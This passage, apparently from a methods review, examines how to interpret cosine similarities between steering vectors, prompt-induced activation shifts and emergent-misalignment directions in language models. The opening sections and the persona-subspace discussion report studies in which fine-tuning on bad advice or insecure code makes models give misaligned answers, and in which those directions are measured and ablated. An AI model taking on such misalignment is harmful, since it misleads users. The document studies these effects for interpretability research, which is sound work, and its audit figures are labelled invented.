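| Qwen | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
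| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | -0.12 | -0.31 to -0.06 |

The Qwen results are the most informative. The directions for bad medical advice and a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos had a cosine of 0.80, although the data sets have little in common except that both are conversations. The same medical advice in two formats gave only 0.46. Content also had an effect, since 0.46 is well above the -0.12 for aesthetic preferences as code, but format mattered more.

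Attenuation could explain part of the gap, because changing the format of the training data also lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, and weaker misalignment may give noisier vectors. But noise pulls a cosine towards zero and would not make it negative at every layer, as it was for medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code. Measuring the split-half reliability of each direction would show how much of the gap is due to noise.

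Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model with medical training, which gave misaligned but coherent answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

This result is hard to reconcile with a single common direction, but the cosine does not explain it either. At a cosine of about -0.04, removing the code direction leaves the medical direction almost intact, so the rate should have barely changed. The negative sign is irrelevant because removing a vector has the same effect as removing its opposite. The code direction may contain something that suppresses misaligned answers in this model, or removing any direction of similar importance might disturb the model. The experiment did not include random directions, which would help distinguish these explanations.

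The 2025 result and the reply are compatible if the high cosines hold for training data in similar formats. The July 2026 study found a cosine of 0.90 between independently trained models, against an empirical baseline of 0.11, but the training data for its three models was all in the form of advice (medical, financial and sports). *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found nearly orthogonal misalignment vectors for different subject areas, even though steering with them produced misaligned answers. It concludes that its models have no single "evilness" vector. However, its cosines are averages over layers, so the vectors could still be similar at a few layers.

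In the 2025 study, the misalignment direction had a cosine of 0.04 with the direction that a minimal fine-tuning update writes into the residual stream. Only 0.16% of one vector's squared length lies along the other, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that in 5,120 dimensions a cosine of 0.04 is 2.9 standard deviations above chance. Calling the directions near-orthogonal therefore describes the size of the cosine without implying that it is indistinguishable from chance. The directions' effects were not independent. Removing the misalignment direction from the update lowered misaligned answers from 17% to 13%, and the resulting difference vectors in later layers reached a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40.

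### Opposite costs, nearly the same direction

The more serious a missed disease is relative to a false alarm, the more patients a doctor should classify as high-risk. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (September 2026) tested whether language models follow this logic. Four models read the records of 768 patients and classified each patient's diabetes risk as HIGH or LOW. The prompt stated how serious a false negative (a missed patient) was relative to a false positive (a false alarm), with ratios from 20:1 to 1:20.

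The researchers computed one mean-difference vector for raising the cost of a false negative from 2 to 20 times that of a false positive, and another for raising the cost of a false positive in the same way:

$$d_{\text{FN}} = \mu(20{:}1) - \mu(2{:}1), \qquad d_{\text{FP}} = \mu(1{:}20) - \mu(1{:}2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation at the last token of the prompt, standardised in the same way for all four conditions. A representation of which answer the costs favour should move in opposite directions in the two cases. But both vectors also include the effect of changing 2 to 20, in the same position and among the same words. If the activations mostly reflect the number, the vectors will point in the same direction.

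Let $u_{\text{FN}}$ and $u_{\text{FP}}$ be the two vectors scaled to length 1. The study splits them into a common part and a differential part:

$$c = \frac{u_{\text{FN}} + u_{\text{FP}}}{2}, \qquad m = \frac{u_{\text{FN}} - u_{\text{FP}}}{2}$$

Adding the parts gives $u_{\text{FN}}$, and subtracting $m$ from $c$ gives $u_{\text{FP}}$. The parts are at right angles, because $c \cdot m$ is a quarter of the difference between two squared lengths of 1. If $\theta$ is the angle between the original vectors, then

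$$\lVert c \rVert^2 = \frac{1 + \cos\theta}{2}, \qquad \lVert m \rVert^2 = \frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2}$$

Perfectly opposed vectors would have no common part, and identical vectors no differential part.

In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine stayed close to the reliability ceiling through the first 30 layers, so the effect of a costlier false negative was barely distinguishable in these data from that of a costlier false positive. In the remaining layers the cosine fell to about 0.8. Overall, according to the study, the common part made up 68% to 94% of the response. If these are shares of squared length, a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to 90%, and 68% corresponds to a cosine of 0.36. The range therefore probably includes some cosines well below 0.8 or compares lengths instead of squared lengths.

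The results of a transfer test are consistent with the cosines. The researchers used the direction for false negatives to rank held-out activations for false positives, and vice versa. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 1.00, whereas opposed directions would have reversed the ranking and given an AUC below 0.5.

It would be easy to conclude that the model ignores which error is costlier, but its answers contradict this. The study applied the same split to the log-odds of answering HIGH, a measure of how strongly the model prefers HIGH to LOW. These are the average changes when the cost ratio rises from 2 to 20, with the study's main wording:

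| Model | Costlier false negatives | Costlier false positives | Common part | Differential part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.713 | -0.244 | +0.235 | +0.479 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | +0.459 | -0.672 | -0.107 | +0.566 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.074 | +0.115 | +0.094 | -0.021 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.268 | +0.272 | +0.270 | -0.002 |

Both larger models moved towards HIGH when false negatives became costlier and towards LOW when false positives did. In Llama-3.1-70B, the differential part of the answers was twice as large as the common part, even though the common part dominated the activations. Evidently, a small component of the residual stream can strongly influence the output, and a high cosine can hide that component. In Qwen-2.5-7B, almost all of the response was common, as if the model reacted only to the larger number.

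The two larger models passed the test with one wording of the costs but failed with two others, so only two of the twelve combinations of model and wording passed. The reliability ceiling does not reflect variation between wordings, because the two halves of the data used to compute it contain different patients but the same wording.

### The mismatched-concept baseline

A better comparison than random directions uses real vectors that have the suspected shared component but not the concept of interest. Random directions lack that component, so they would not have exposed the effect of the number 20. For an honesty prompt, the mismatched-concept baseline is the set of cosines between the prompt-induced shift and steering vectors for politeness, brevity and other concepts.

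The baseline also gives a rough estimate of the similarity that remains. Suppose every vector consists of the same shared part $c$ and a specific part of length $\lVert s \rVert$, and specific parts for different concepts are at right angles. Let $M$ be the matched cosine and $N$ the average mismatched one. If $s_p$ and $s_v$ are the specific parts of the prompt-induced shift and the matching steering vector,

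$$M = \frac{\lVert c \rVert^2 + s_p \cdot s_v}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert s \rVert^2}, \qquad N = \frac{\lVert c \rVert^2}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert s \rVert^2}$$

Subtracting $N$ from $M$, and dividing by $1 - N$, leaves only the specific parts:

$$\frac{M - N}{1 - N} = \frac{s_p \cdot s_v}{\lVert s \rVert^2} = \cos(s_p, s_v)$$

With a matched cosine of 0.4 and a baseline of 0.35, (matched − baseline) / (1 − baseline) is 0.08, so nearly all the alignment comes from the shared part. With a baseline of 0.05, the result is 0.37. If all the vectors are equally noisy, the reliability ceiling replaces the 1 in the denominator.

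*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* uses directions for the same emotion from different speakers as the matched case. Their cosine similarity exceeded that with the nearest other emotion by 0.58 for sadness, 0.05 for anger, and 0.01 for happiness (0.60 against 0.59). Steering results followed this pattern. According to an emotion classifier, the sad vector made the model's speech sound sad, but the angry and surprised vectors mostly made it sound happy. The happy vector also made speech sound happy, but with such a small margin, the effect may not come from anything specific to happiness.

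The mismatched vectors should differ from the matched one only in the concept. In the Qwen results of Li and colleagues, the cosine between medical advice as chat and medical advice as code is 0.46. The right baseline for this is the -0.12 for aesthetic preferences as code, since both comparisons cross formats, and not the 0.80 between two chat data sets. By the formula above, the parts specific to medical advice would have a cosine of (0.46 + 0.12)/(1 + 0.12), or about 0.52. This figure is rough because the formula assumes one shared part with the same sign in every vector, which a negative baseline does not fit.

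A baseline built from closely related concepts is too strict, because some of their similarity may be real. Anger and surprise, for example, are both high-arousal emotions. In the misalignment studies, medical and aesthetic training differ in subject but both cause misalignment, so comparing them cannot show whether a common direction represents misalignment. Testing that requires a contrast on something other than misalignment.

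*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* kept the content fixed by comparing a model's activations on the same response after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious. The differences gave a four-dimensional persona subspace (a set of directions) for each of four subject areas, and similar contrasts gave subspaces for style and topic. On a scale where 1 means identical, the persona subspaces from different areas had an average overlap of 0.513, which is 657 times the overlap of random subspaces. The style subspaces overlapped even more, at 0.801, so high agreement across subject areas is not specific to misalignment.

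Comparing the parts that each contrast shared across subjects is more informative. The shared persona part had an overlap of 0.182 with the shared style part and 0.097 with the shared topic part. Most of the shared persona part therefore lies outside style and topic, although 0.182 is far above the 0.0016 expected from random subspaces.

### Subtracting the mean vector

Another remedy is to estimate the shared component as the average of all the difference vectors and subtract it from each. With $K$ vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_K$, the centred vectors are $w_k = v_k - \bar v$. This introduces a bias of its own, because the centred vectors always add up to zero:

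$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_k w_k \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \ne k} w_j \cdot w_k$$

The first sum has $K$ terms and the second has $K(K-1)$. If the centred vectors have equal length, dividing by that squared length and solving for the average cosine gives

$$\text{average cosine} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

If n vectors have similar lengths after their mean is subtracted, their average pairwise cosine is about -1/(n-1). This is -1 for two vectors, -0.5 for three, -0.25 for five and -0.01 for 101. For unrelated vectors, it is also the expected cosine of each pair. The average does not depend on how similar the vectors were before centring, so a negative average afterwards is not evidence about the concepts.

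To compare prompts with steering vectors, a researcher can centre the $K$ prompt-induced shifts and the $K$ steering vectors separately. If the two sets are unrelated, their cosines are zero on average after centring. But centring also makes each centred shift's inner products with the $K$ centred steering vectors sum to zero. With four concepts and vectors of equal length, a matched cosine of 0.6 therefore forces the three mismatched cosines to average -0.2. The resulting gap of 0.8 is larger than the matched cosine but adds no evidence, because the matched cosine already determines it.

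Centring is most useful for raw activations, which share a large offset. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered the activations of the language model Pythia-160m and compared the cluster averages. Subtracting the overall mean activation lowered the averages' mean pairwise cosine from 0.362 to 0.002, and from 0.298 to -0.001 in a vision model. These averages are not difference vectors. Zeng and colleagues note that centring activations leaves difference vectors unchanged, so any component the difference vectors share remains unless the researcher centres the difference vectors themselves.

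Centring can also raise a correlation overall while lowering it within subsets of the data. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) compared Mistral-7B's internal distances between demographic groups with differences in how those groups answered real surveys. The 169 groups belonged to six types, such as age combined with party or race combined with religion. Centring raised the correlation across all types together from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it within each of the three types that Robbani checked.

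Robbani attributes the overall gain from centring to differences in scale between types and does not use it for the main results. The same could happen with steering vectors if a study pools different families, such as emotions and writing styles. A single mean would mostly adjust for the distance between the two families, so it is safer to check the effect of centring within each family as well.

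### Residualising and removing a direction

Residualising removes from each vector everything that the other vectors can predict. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, applied it to steering vectors for three parts of an empathic reply: acknowledging feelings, interpreting the situation and asking questions to explore it. At layer 15, the cosines in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B changed as follows:

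| Pair | Llama before | Llama after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings and exploring | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Feelings and interpreting | -0.29 | 0.29 | -0.25 | 0.24 |
| Exploring and interpreting | -0.45 | 0.45 | -0.53 | 0.53 |

The change of sign follows from the algebra, so it isn't evidence of a hidden similarity. If $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors with cosine $r$, removing from each its component along the other gives $u - rv$ and $v - ru$. Their inner product is $-r(1-r^2)$ and each has squared length $1-r^2$, so their cosine is exactly $-r$.

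With three vectors the result also depends on the other two cosines. If $r_{12}$, $r_{13}$ and $r_{23}$ are the original values, the first two vectors end up with a cosine of

$$-\frac{r_{12} - r_{13}\,r_{23}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{13}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}}$$

Putting the original Llama cosines into this formula gives 0.06, 0.29 and 0.45, the values in the table, so the residualised cosines add no information to the original ones. To remove a suspected nuisance, such as response length, it is better to estimate its direction from separate data and remove that one direction from every vector.

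*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* removed the leading direction shared by its four emotion vectors, which accounted for 61% to 64% of their total squared length. This changed the cosine between "angry" and "happy" from 0.69 to -0.56. Much of this change again follows algebraically from the removal. The remainders sum to zero when each is weighted by its original vector's cosine with the removed direction. Those cosines were 0.89 to 0.94 for anger, happiness and surprise but only 0.245 for sadness, so the remainders of the first three nearly cancel. Their pairwise cosines must therefore average about -0.4, close to the -0.5 for three centred vectors.

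The shared direction also contributed to the intended effect, since removing it entirely lowered the angry vector's score for sounding angry from 0.184 to 0.016. Removing only half of it raised that score from 0.184 to 0.288 and reduced the vector's tendency to sound happy from 0.334 to 0.162. However, removing half does not help every vector, as it lowered the surprised vector's score for surprise from 0.139 to 0.044.

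*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports the same difficulty with vectors for five personality traits. Making all the vectors orthogonal reduced their overlap but substantially weakened steering, so the researchers orthogonalised only the pairs with a cosine above 0.5. A component that inflates the cosine between two vectors can also help them steer. The mismatched-concept baseline measures how much such a component contributes to the cosine without removing it from the vectors.

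## Three comparisons of prompts with steering vectors

Three recent studies compared the activation shifts caused by prompts with steering vectors in the same model. None measured how closely a prompt's shift aligns with steering vectors for other concepts, but they reported other numbers that provide some of the missing comparison points.

### Seven ways to build one steering vector

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each behaviour has a data set of multiple-choice questions, with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The researchers computed each vector at layer 13 from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Braun's thesis describes the same experiments at greater length.

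They varied three parts of the training text: the answer token at the end, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples that do the same. At least one has to differ between the two conditions, which leaves seven combinations. They recorded the activation at the answer token if the text ended with one, and at the last token of the prompt otherwise.

The standard steering vector contrasts only the answers. A vector built without answers contrasts only the prompts, so it is close to a prompt-induced shift, except that the comparison run has an opposite prompt instead of none. The cosines were as follows:

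| Prompt types compared | Range of cosines |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Both with an answer token | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Both with an answer token plus an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| Both without an answer token | 0.32 to 0.44 |

The lowest cosine, 0.07, must come from a pair in which only one type had an answer token. In 4,096 dimensions, it is still 4.5 standard deviations above the isotropic baseline. Braun attributes such low cosines partly to the difference in token position. If so, they are weaker evidence about prompts. A researcher could remove this difference by recording the prompt's effect at the answer token too, keeping the answer fixed and changing only the instruction.

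The highest cosines, on the other hand, may be inflated. The vectors for an instruction followed by an answer and for five examples followed by an answer both include the contrast between the two answers, so they would overlap even if the instruction and the examples had unrelated effects.

Despite these differences in direction, all seven types moved the model towards the intended answers on average, and none was clearly best. Their effects were also correlated across the 36 data sets, at above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Some data sets may be easy to steer, perhaps with almost any vector, so these correlations don't establish that the different types of vector do the same thing in the model. The researchers did not test random directions to check this.

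Correlations across individual questions are a stricter test, and the results were mixed. The vector from five examples without an answer correlated negatively with many of the others. Measurement noise is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers read each effect directly from the model's logits. So the vectors probably work in partly different ways, even though they succeed on the same data sets.

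The 36 behaviours would also provide a good mismatched-concept baseline. For any two prompt types, a researcher could compare the first type's vector for each behaviour with the second type's vectors for the other 35, which gives 1,260 mismatched cosines without running the model again. If these averaged 0.3, for example, a matched cosine of 0.32 would be almost no evidence of similarity specific to the behaviour.

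### Agreement among pairs and reliability of their average

Braun also measured the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector, which is the average of those differences. Steering worked better on data sets where these cosines were high. This directional agreement describes single pairs, so it differs from split-half reliability, which describes their average.

If all the pair differences are $k$ times as long as the steering vector $\bar d$, their average cosine with it is $1/k$, because their components along $\bar d$ average $\lVert \bar d \rVert$. Braun found that the differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable data sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. Assuming equal lengths within each data set, these ratios imply average cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25, respectively.

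The same ratio gives the reliability. The variance of the pair differences is about $k^2 - 1$ times the squared length of the true difference, so two independent vectors from $n$ pairs each have an expected cosine of

$$R \approx \frac{n}{n + k^2 - 1}$$

| Agreement ($1/k$) | $R$ with 10 pairs | $R$ with 50 pairs | $R$ with 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
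| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Adding pairs raises the reliability but does not change the agreement. With 250 pairs, even an agreement of 0.25 gives a reliability of 0.94. Sampling error therefore cannot explain the standard steering vector's low cosines with vectors from other prompt types, unless those vectors were much noisier.

When vectors were built from instructions without an answer, a vector from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all 500. This may simply be a result of reusing the same instructions. If every pair in a data set uses the same two instructions, the differences will share everything that distinguishes those two texts, including their wording and length.

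Braun and colleagues chose not to compare the prompt types statistically, partly because repeated draws of 200 to 500 samples gave vectors with cosines above 0.99. That figure may be too high for the least steerable data sets, since repeated draws from one data set share pairs. This hardly affects the conclusion, because most of the cosines between prompt types are far below a ceiling of either 0.94 or 0.99.

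High agreement also widens the shuffled-label baseline. If the differences have equal length and an average agreement of 0.5, the shuffled cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.5 or more. A shuffled-label test would therefore be hardest to pass on the data sets that are easiest to steer.

### Similar activations from dissimilar vectors

*Steer Like the LLM* (May 2026) measures the effect of a steering prompt and tries to reproduce it. The researchers had a model answer with the prompt, then ran the same answer through the model without it. Subtracting the activations gives the shift the prompt caused at each token. The shifts were strong at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could have turned towards or away from the trait, but very weak at many other tokens.

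The researchers then trained steering methods to imitate these shifts. The methods added a vector at either one layer or every layer, with a strength that was either the same for every token or calculated from each token's activation. A method's error was the length of the difference between its shift and the prompt's shift, divided by the length of the prompt's shift. A perfect imitation has an error of 0, and no steering has an error of 1.

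They also measured this error between prompts that asked for the same trait in different words. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the best method, which steered every layer with token-specific strengths, had a lower error than the reworded prompts from layer 10 onwards. The version with constant strength also had a low error. Across three traits, the two methods scored 92.5 and 95.8 out of 100 for expressing the trait, and the prompt scored 91.5, with equal coherence.

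Yet the vectors that these two methods added at each layer had low cosines with each other. To see how this can happen, suppose a model has two layers and two-dimensional activations. A prompt shifts the activations by (10, 0) after the first layer and (11, 0) after the second, and the second layer passes on whatever the first one added.

| | Method A | Method B | Cosine between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
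| Vector added at layer 1 | (10, 1) | (10, -1) | 0.98 |
| Vector added at layer 2 | (1, -1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Total shift after layer 2 | (11, 0) | (11, 0) | 1 |

Both methods have an error of only 0.1 after the first layer and none after the second, but their second vectors are at right angles. Each layer's vector is a small correction to a large total, so a small difference in the total can change the correction completely. Joint training allows this because it adjusts all the layers' vectors together, so a later vector can compensate for an earlier one. The output of a real layer also depends on what earlier layers added, which gives training more ways to reach the same total.

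The study also found that vectors from single-layer methods were nearly orthogonal to those from all-layer methods at the same layer. This comparison is uneven because a single-layer vector has to supply the whole shift, while an all-layer vector supplies one layer's share. An ordinary mean-difference vector also measures the whole shift up to its layer, so comparing it with an all-layer vector is uneven too.

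A better comparison would use the total shifts that the prompt and the steering method produce at the same tokens. The study's error measure already limits their cosine. If the error $r$ is below 1, the steered shift lies within a distance of $r$ times the prompt's shift from that shift, and some geometry gives

$$\cos \ge \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

An error of 0.5 therefore guarantees a cosine of at least 0.87. An error above 1 guarantees no minimum cosine, but it doesn't prove that the direction is wrong, because a steered shift that is three times too long has an error of 2 even when its direction is exactly right. This applies to the single-layer methods, whose errors rose above 1 at the layer where they added the vector. To understand what a prompt does at one layer, the researchers recommend replacing only that layer's contribution in a run that otherwise keeps the prompt.

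### A displacement that stands in for a prompt

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) derived a steering direction from how a prompt acts through attention. An attention head computes a weighted average of the earlier tokens' values, weighting each value by how well its token's key matches the current token's query.

Let the last token of the input have weight $a_t$ and value $v_t$. Adding a prompt token with weight $a_p$ and value $v_p$ puts another term in the average. The head's output would be the same without the prompt token if the last input token had

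$$\text{weight} = a_t + a_p, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

Zhu and Zhu prove that a single displacement of that token's activation can achieve both if some direction changes the token's weight without changing its value. The proof covers one head and holds the other activations fixed. A real layer has many heads, which may need incompatible displacements, so Zhu and Zhu solved for the displacement that best matched all the heads at the first generated token.

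Zhu and Zhu then compared this displacement with a mean-difference vector for safety in OLMo 3 7B. The displacement imitated a safety prompt at the end of each of 100 inputs. The mean-difference vector was the average activation over 100 benign texts minus the average over 100 harmful ones. The cosines were positive at every layer tested. They call the two directions "highly correlated" in the main text but describe only "partial directional alignment" in the appendix, which is the safer description.

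Positive cosines alone are weak evidence. Half of all unrelated pairs have a positive cosine, and neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a chance alignment at one layer would probably recur at the next. The cosines may also need to be fairly large to be distinguishable from chance. In the instruction-tuned OLMo 3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found only 14.7 effective dimensions at the end of the prompt, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 for covariance-matched cosines. This figure is only a rough guide, because the displacement is the solution to a matching problem and may not vary as activations do.

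The researchers also built directions for sentiment, politeness and answer format, which are enough for a mismatched-concept baseline. If the displacement for the safety prompt had similar cosines with those directions, the alignment would reflect instructions in general. The study's main result does not depend on the cosine, because the researchers measured the effect on behaviour directly. Steering only the last token of the input with mean-difference vectors often retained much of the behavioural effect of steering throughout the answer.

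The table sets out the comparison points that each study reported for its cosines:

| | Braun | *Steer Like the LLM* | Zhu and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or shuffled-label baseline | None | None | None |
| Mismatched-concept baseline | None | None | None |
| Reliability | Repeated draws above 0.99 | Reworded prompts, for activations only | None |
| Confidence interval | None | None | None |

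### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher measures all the comparison points for the prompt "Be honest." and an honesty steering vector, at one layer chosen in advance. The two vectors have 4,096 dimensions and come from separate questions, so they share no runs. Their observed cosine is 0.42. All the numbers in this audit are invented.

| Comparison | Value | What a cosine of 0.42 permits one to conclude |
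|---|---|---|
| Isotropic standard deviation | 0.016 | At 26 standard deviations above zero, the vectors are not unrelated random directions |
| Shuffled-label 95th percentile | 0.30 | The alignment depends on which answers carry which label |
| Mismatched-concept mean | 0.33 | Most of the alignment is not specific to honesty |
| Reliability ceiling | 0.60 | Sampling error hides some of the alignment, and the true cosine is about 0.70 |
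| 95% interval for the cosine | 0.34 to 0.50 | Sampling error alone probably does not explain the distance from the ceiling |

The shuffled-label result rules out that any labelling of the same answers would do as well. It does not rule out a confound that follows the labels, such as the word "No" in every honest answer.

A report of the mismatched-concept mean should include its spread. Suppose the mean comes from 12 other steering vectors, with cosines between 0.24 and 0.41. Honesty then ranks first of 13, which would happen by chance 1 time in 13 (7.7%). To get below 5% with this ranking, the researcher would need at least 20 other concepts.

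The matched and mismatched cosines all use the same prompt-induced shift, so their errors are related. It is therefore better to recompute the gap between them each time a topic is left out than to check whether the interval for the matched cosine, 0.34 to 0.50, excludes 0.33, which it barely does. Suppose the interval for this gap of 0.09 runs from 0.01 to 0.17. Then the honesty vector probably aligns better with the prompt than these 12 vectors do on average, though perhaps only slightly. This interval can disagree with the ranking because it reflects the choice of questions, while the ranking reflects the choice of concepts.

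The ceiling of 0.60 is calculated from the cosines between split halves, which are 0.56 for the prompt-induced shift and 0.33 for the steering vector. The Spearman–Brown correction raises these to reliabilities of 0.72 and 0.50, and the square root of their product is 0.60. Without the correction, the ceiling in the audit would be only 0.43, and the observed 0.42 would look like near-perfect agreement. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* describes a ceiling taken from the cosine between half-sample vectors and does not mention this correction.

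In the audit, the prompt and the steering vector share a direction, but most of what they share also appears in vectors for other concepts. The evidence that some of it is specific to honesty is suggestive, and the 26 standard deviations add almost nothing to these findings.

### Scores with zero at chance

Combining the five comparison points into one score would make them easier to report. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose a null-calibrated similarity score that sets chance to 0 and keeps perfect similarity at 1. They developed it to compare how two different models represent the same inputs, where many similarity measures give wider models higher scores even when the representations are unrelated.

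The method shuffles which input in one model goes with which input in the other, and recomputes the similarity after each shuffle. With 200 shuffles and a significance level of 0.05, it sorts the 200 shuffled values together with the observed one and takes the 191st of the 201 as the threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

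where $s$ is the observed similarity and $s_{\max}$ its largest possible value, usually 1. The researchers report a p-value alongside the score.

Calibration removed much of one apparent trend supporting the claim that image and language models become more alike as they improve, but left another intact. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether two models agree on which inputs are nearest neighbours.

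The natural equivalent for a prompt and a steering vector is to shuffle the condition labels. The audit's threshold of 0.30 gives a score of (0.42 - 0.30)/(1 - 0.30), or 0.17.

Researchers who study steering often report the layer with the highest cosine. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and record the highest value, so the threshold accounts for this search. If the audit had searched 32 layers with independent, normally distributed shuffled cosines, the threshold would rise from 0.30 to about 0.54, and a cosine of 0.42 would score zero. Real layers are correlated, so the true threshold would be between those two values.

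The guarantee depends on exchangeability, and the researchers note that grouped data need shuffles that preserve the groups. They add that similarity has no ground-truth scale, so a score of 0.17 does not mean that the vectors have 17% of anything in common.

### Rescaling between a floor and a ceiling

With noisy vectors, even identical true directions would not produce a cosine of 1. An obvious modification is to replace the maximum with the reliability ceiling:

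$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The audit's result depends on the choice of floor. It is 0.12/0.30, or 0.40, with the shuffled-label threshold, and 0.09/0.27, or 0.33, with the mismatched-concept mean. Only the second ratio has a geometric meaning. If all the vectors have the same shared component and are equally noisy, it estimates the cosine between the parts specific to honesty.

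More data also affects the two floors differently. Suppose the researcher collects enough questions to raise the ceiling to 0.95. If the true directions stay the same, the observed cosine rises to about 0.67 and the mismatched mean to 0.52, and the score based on the mismatched mean remains 0.33. But the spread of shuffled cosines barely depends on sample size, so the threshold based on it stays at 0.30. The score that uses this threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.56, even though the model hasn't changed.

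Even the better version becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the floor. Keeping the observed cosine at 0.42 and the floor at 0.33, different estimates of the ceiling give these scores:

| Estimated ceiling | Rescaled score |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 1.29 |
| 0.35 | 4.50 |
| 0.32 | -9.00 |

A score above 1 may mean that the ceiling estimate is too low by chance, or that the vectors have correlated errors, as with the back-translated messages that Said and colleagues studied. Capping such scores at 1 would make a failed assumption look like a perfect match.

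The uncertainty grows in the same way. In the audit, dividing the interval for the gap by 0.27 gives a score between 0.04 and 0.63, even with the floor and ceiling treated as exact. If noisier vectors halved all the cosines, the observed value would be 0.21, the floor 0.165 and the ceiling 0.30. The score would still be 0.33, but if the interval for the gap stayed as wide as before, the score could be anywhere from -0.26 to 0.93.

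Using 1 as the maximum does not prevent this problem when the baseline is very wide. For raw activations in Qwen2.5-7B, Reblitz-Richardson's covariance-matched cosines had a 95th percentile of 0.995. With that threshold, a cosine of 0.999 would score 0.8 and one of 0.994 would score zero.

Multiplying an assumed true value by the ceiling avoids the unstable division. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text in a prompt changes models' answers, used reliability this way. On one benchmark, the attenuation factor was at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would appear as 0.22 or more.

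In the audit, a true cosine of 1 would appear as 0.60, one of 0.70 as 0.42 and one of 0.55 as 0.33. If the ceiling were only 0.08, as it is for one of the Yoruba directions, every true cosine from 0 to 1 would appear as a value between 0 and 0.08. A researcher would see from this narrow range that the data are not enough to distinguish between them, whereas a rescaled score might have been 0.7 and hidden the problem.
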